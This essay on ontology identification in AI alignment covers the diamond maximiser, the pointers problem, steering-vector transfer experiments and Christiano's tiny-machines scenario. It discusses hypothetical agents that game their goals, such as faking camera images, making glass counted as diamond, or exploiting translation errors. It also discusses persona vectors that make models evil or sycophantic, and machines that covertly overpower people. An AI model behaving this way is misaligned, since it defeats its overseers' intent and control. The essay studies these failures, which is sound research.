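In a well-known AI safety thought experiment, programmers must write a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the world as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent's model represents each atom as a token with a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens.

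Real carbon atoms are divisible, with electrons around a nucleus that contains six protons. If the agent can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, its best explanation of its observations is that a giant computer made of such atoms simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the outer world that contains this computer, regardless of how much diamond there is in ours. It is hard to predict what it would do.

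If the agent adopts nuclear physics, its new model has no type-6 tokens to count. Someone who knows how the two theories correspond would count nuclei with six protons instead, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon in an arbitrary program that predicts camera images. Rewarding the agent for camera images of diamonds would not help, because it could hold a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. It could ask its programmers what they meant, but "programmer" is also a term from the old model, and the agent might not know what it refers to in the new one.

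A model can also change how it represents diamonds without any new physics, because further training finds a more efficient representation. This would probably happen much sooner than a revolution in physics, so the problem also affects ordinary retraining.

The task is usually called ontology identification, where "ontology" broadly means an agent's stock of concepts. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the name covers several problems of different difficulty. Some come from a change in the level of detail. Replacing carbon atoms with six-proton nuclei is a fairly simple reduction. Translation is harder when many different fine-grained arrangements can make up the same coarse-grained thing, and harder still when the two vocabularies have no common measure. Other problems come from a change in the physical or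 social context in which the goal applies.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth described a version of the problem for people, who mostly care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people. In his formal version, a person chooses actions to maximise E[u(X)], the expected value of a utility function u whose inputs X include latent variables in her own world model. She wants u(X) itself to be high, not only her estimate of it. For instance, she may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is happy, although she will never find out. The pointers problem is to determine which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent variables she cares about.

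An AI system that learns from her estimates can get this badly wrong. Suppose it shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank worlds with pictures of mass graves low, and such pictures mostly come from news reports. The system may conclude that people want massacres to stay out of the news.

Some latent variables in one model have no counterpart in the other. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Demski gives a less exotic example, in which people think of depression as a single hidden condition, while an AI models many symptoms that reinforce each other and has no variable for depression. It would be a mistake for the AI to settle for convincing people that depression has been cured, but if it adopted their cruder model, it would give worse treatment.

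Demski suggests that people can trust a model they do not share. A patient may believe that a good psychiatrist judges depression better than she does, even if she cannot follow the psychiatrist's theory. On this view, an AI should use the model that people expect, by their own standards, to track depression best. Demski wants the method to fail gracefully when no good translation exists, instead of returning the best one available.

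An AI that understands English might still use a familiar word for a different concept than people do. Its concept of a fusion power generator, for example, might cover only what matters for producing power, while a person's concept includes being safe to stand next to. This is one answer to a reader who objected that a capable AI will understand English, so people can name the things they care about. The objection has become stronger as language models have improved. Wentworth also replied that understanding a request does not make a system carry it out as intended. Suppose people train a system to get them to press a button, and they press it when they like a design. The system may interpret their request correctly and still give them a design with side effects they won't notice until later.

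### Missing and divided concepts

A goal can fail to translate because the new model lacks a distinction that the goal depends on. Suppose a person values a diamond at 1 and a piece of glass at 0, but the new model has only one state for both, "clear stone". If 90% of the clear stones in the data were diamonds, a probabilistic translation map φ gives "clear stone" a value of 0.9. This is a fair estimate for a stone in a jeweller's window. But an agent that makes clear stones will use the easiest method, which is to melt sand into glass, and will credit itself with 0.9 for each piece that the person values at 0. A better φ cannot fix this, because both kinds of stone are the same state in the new model, so someone has to train the new model to tell them apart.

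The new model may instead divide one concept into several, with nothing in the original goal to rank them. After learning about neutrons, the diamond maximiser has three kinds of carbon: carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14. Its goal could be translated to count diamonds made from all three, or only from carbon-12. About 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, so both translations give nearly the same total for natural diamonds, and examples of those diamonds hardly help to choose between them. The totals could differ much more if the agent can build diamonds from any kind of carbon. Half of the atoms in a carbon-14 diamond turn into nitrogen within about 5,730 years, so whether such diamonds should count depends partly on how long people wanted them to last.

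The moral status of chimpanzees raises the same kind of question as the middle cell of de Blanc's corridor. A person who has always valued other people as wholes may learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees share some of them. How much a chimpanzee counts is then a decision about her values, which better data about chimpanzees can inform but not settle.

### A small error under hard optimisation

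Even if both models contain the right concept, the map between them may be slightly wrong. Suppose the goal is to move as far as possible in a certain direction in the new model's state space, and the translated direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the right one. A push of length t along the translated direction moves the state 0.9t in the right direction, so 90% of the gain survives. It also moves the state sideways by

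√(1 − 0.9²) × t = 0.436t.

Suppose sideways movement does no harm up to 2 units, and each further unit lowers the value by 3. Harm then starts at a push of 2/0.436, or about 4.6.

| Push along the translated direction | Gain | Sideways movement | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 8.7 | −2.2 |

Someone who tried only pushes of length 4 or less would see steady improvement. The agent's own score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it equals the length of the push and keeps rising. The harm values are invented, and the result depends on them. If each extra sideways unit caused less than about 2.1 units of harm, the gain would outweigh the harm at any length.

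A more accurate map delays the harm. With a cosine of 0.99, the harm starts at a push of 14, and with a cosine of 0.999, it starts at 45. Each tenfold cut in the difference between the cosine and 1 allows only about three times as much optimisation.

### Carrying steering vectors between models

Most of the available experiments use steering vectors. Researchers typically find one by averaging a model's activations over examples with some property, such as truthfulness, and subtracting the average over examples without it. Adding the result to the model's activations makes its output more truthful. A steering vector is much simpler than a utility function, but it represents something people might want more of, and researchers can test whether it has the same effect in another model.

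Linear maps can carry steering vectors between models of the same family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried vectors for the language of a reply from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The carried vectors could make the larger model reply in another language without being prompted to. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, likewise used vectors found in a small model to steer a larger one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted the map on the vectors that two models assign to their output tokens. In most cases, the carried vectors showed trends similar to those of the originals.

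Jiralerspong and Bricken used their crosscoder to carry vectors between families, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B. They took three "persona vectors" from Llama, which make it evil, sycophantic (full of flattery) or prone to hallucinate. For each vector vᴬ, they found the ten shared dictionary entries whose Llama directions had the highest cosines with it. They then averaged the Qwen directions of the same entries, weighted by these cosines wᵢ:

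vᴮ = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢᴮ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Finally, they rescaled the result to the length of the original vector.

Sample replies illustrate the results. The sycophantic vector made both models agree and flatter excessively. With the hallucinating vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. With the evil vector, Llama's replies were dark and nihilistic, while Qwen's were manipulative. These effects are clear even though no single entry captured the vectors (the highest cosines were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26), but sample replies do not show how strong or reliable the effects are.

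The published cosines also give a rough estimate of what this translation loses. If the ten Llama directions were perpendicular to each other, the cosine between their weighted sum and the original vector would be √(Σwᵢ²). That gives 0.85 for the evil vector, 0.79 for the sycophantic one and 0.73 for the hallucinating one. The directions probably overlap, which would make the true figures lower. This loss occurs within Llama, before anything reaches Qwen. At a cosine of 0.73, each unit of steering includes a component of 0.68 units perpendicular to the original vector.

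The descriptions of the ten entries suggest where the sideways movement goes. For the hallucinating vector, they include formal writing, corporate and legal language, numbered lists and satirical news, which are largely features of how a confident invention sounds. If the carried vector were subtracted to make Qwen more truthful, part of the effect might just be less formal writing.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested how well individual dictionary entries transfer between the models, using a separately trained affine map instead of the crosscoder. They steered both models at strengths from 0 to 10 on three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something", and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. An entry for legal language about time limits and problems scored 5 because both models kept using the word "problem". An entry for floating islands scored 1 because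 Llama described island resorts while Qwen repeated phrases about "the user".

The judge had instructions to ignore incoherent text and differences in the strength at which an effect appeared, so the score measures whether two effects have the same subject and reflects little of their size or side effects. A low score is also weak evidence that a concept is missing. Llama entries for hiking trails and severe winter weather got the lowest similarity score, although Qwen surely has both concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same point about political entries, claiming only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to the direction.

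### Detecting a concept and producing it

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for side effects by comparing all steering vectors at strengths that changed a model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. They also compared steering vectors with probes, which detect a concept by computing the dot product w · h of a fixed direction w and an activation h.

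A probe is closer to a goal than a steering vector is, because it scores states. Suppose an affine map φ(h) = Mh + b takes the new model's activations to the old model's. For a linear goal U(s) = w · s,

U(φ(h)) = w · (Mh + b) = (Mᵀw) · h + constant.

The translated goal is thus a probe in the new model with direction Mᵀw, which is how Sadeghi and Becker translated their probes. A steering vector is a change of state, so they multiplied it by the matrix of a map in the opposite direction, from the old model to the new one.

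Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text and tested them on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with one case for each concept and ordered pair of models. Probes carried to a new model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of that model's own probes. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own vectors. The vector kept a smaller share than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases, but nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance, so Sadeghi and Becker describe the difference as a tendency. Part of it may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral text, and part from the measure of probe performance, which can show only small differences between probes that score near its maximum.

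This looks encouraging because a linear goal transfers in the same way as a probe, but a probe that detects a property well may be a poor guide to producing it. Within each model, the best probe for truthfulness had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the simple difference between averages. A probe can use anything that correlates with truth in the test texts, so an agent that tries to raise the probe's score may produce more of that instead of more truth.

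Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, examined side effects in more detail. Pushing a model towards "dog", for example, should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They used the Jacobian lens to find, for each word, the direction at a given layer that most raises a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between two language models' directions for 6,000 words, used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words, and compared their effects on 2,499 further words with those of the receiving model's own directions. Across 56 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78. Carried directions therefore have largely the right side effects, at least for single words.

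Translation between text and images depended on how the image model had been trained. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between Llama's vectors for "elephant" and "dog" and added it to the representation of one half of a picture of two dogs in Qwen3-VL, a model trained on both images and text. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant in that half. Across similar tests with several objects and source models, Qwen3-VL named the new object in the correct half 92% of the time.

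In image classifiers that had never seen text, vectors from language models had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and the effect in the other direction was 20%. About two-thirds of the effect was shared with closely related classes, so a vector for one breed of dog might mostly favour dogs in general. For a goal about a particular breed, this map would lose most of the relevant information, but it would still pass a test that checked only for a dog.

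### An agent that plans against the translated goal

In all these tests, the researchers chose the vector and the strength, and could stop before the output degraded. The choice of strength can change which map looks better. In the Qwen3-VL tests on whole pictures, the best linear map beat the rotation by 85% to 72% at a low strength. At a higher strength, the rotation reached 87% and the linear map got worse.

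A planning agent will choose the reachable state with the highest translated score, which need not lie straight along the translated direction. In the example with a cosine of 0.9, let x be the distance moved in the correct direction and y the distance moved sideways, so that the translated score is 0.9x + 0.436y. Suppose the agent can move three times as far sideways as in the correct direction, so that it can reach any state with x² + (y/3)² ≤ 1.

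| | Right direction (x) | Sideways (y) | Translated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight push along the translated direction | 0.99 | 0.48 | 1.10 |
| Plan with the highest translated score | 0.57 | 2.47 | 1.59 |

The map and the available effort are the same in both rows. The planner gets a 45% higher score but about 40% less of what people wanted, and it has passed the 2 units at which the harm starts. A steering test that tried only the straight push would have shown a good translation with almost no side effects. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines try to maximise it.

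Li and colleagues came closest to a test with a planner when they joined halves of different world models and used the combination to plan. But their planners had a goal image to reach and could not score higher than by reaching it. A goal such as "as much diamond as possible" has no such limit, so an agent has more to gain from mistakes in the map. Restricting the agent to plans similar to those on which people have checked the translation can reduce the danger, but it also rules out new and possibly better plans.

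### Tiny machines

Christiano asked how much it matters that even c, the intended map from an AI's model to a person's, loses information. His example is a plan in which an AI builds tiny machines that the person's model cannot represent. Translated into human terms, the plan appears to leave people in control, even though the machines could easily overpower them and computers made of these machines are steering the future.

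He first expected this to be a severe problem but tentatively came to think it is probably manageable, unless something unrelated to translation goes wrong first. He argues that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. People want to stay safe, think carefully and keep their options open. If they succeed, they will eventually learn about the machines and can then decide what to do. The machines can interfere with this only by changing something in the person's model.

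For example, the machines might bias seemingly random events in people's brains so that people choose to make more paperclips. Suppose 51% of these events favour paperclips instead of 50%. No one could detect the bias from a single event, but out of 10,000 events about 5,100 would favour paperclips, where one would expect 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. The bias is therefore a fact about events that a person's model contains, even if she never learns what causes it. An AI that understands the machines could report the bias without counting the events.

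The reply works less well while the machines are idle, because until they act, the world looks the same in human terms with or without them. Suppose the machines will take over in ten years. If the goal scores only the next year, the translated goal cannot distinguish the plan with the machines from the plan without them. If it scores the whole future, it can, because the plan with the machines ends with people losing control, which the person's model can represent and c would return.

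Christiano considers an AI that looks only a few weeks ahead. He argues that if its plan still serves some distant goal, some reasoning about the distant future must have gone into it, and people need that reasoning to answer their questions too. This reply therefore depends on honest answers. An AI that had learned c\* would report what people would come to believe from their observations, which the machines might be able to control.

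De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula that makes the reply more exact. He argues that people value many things for their effects, which is why we can be confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value of o in itself and the xᵢ are other outcomes that it affects. In its simple version, the impact is

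Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

Let o be the existence of the machines and x be people staying in control, which is worth 100 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the AI gives x a 60% chance with the machines and a 99% chance without them. The impact of the machines is then 100 × (0.60 − 0.99) = −39, so the machines are bad even though nobody has ever expressed an opinion about them.

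But P in this formula stands for the person's own beliefs. If she has never thought of such machines, her model may give x a probability of 99% either way, and the impact is zero. Christiano's reply needs her values combined with the AI's probabilities. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when someone's values rest on false beliefs, as when a person smokes because she thinks it is harmless. Demski sees a risk in simply using the AI's beliefs. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person does not trust that belief, the AI can make plans she has good reason to reject, even if it has her utility function exactly right.

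We also can't infer r(o), the value of the machines in themselves, from their effects. If the machines could suffer, most people would probably want that suffering to count, even if it never affected anything in those people's own model of the world. But a goal they stated before they knew about the machines gives that suffering no weight.
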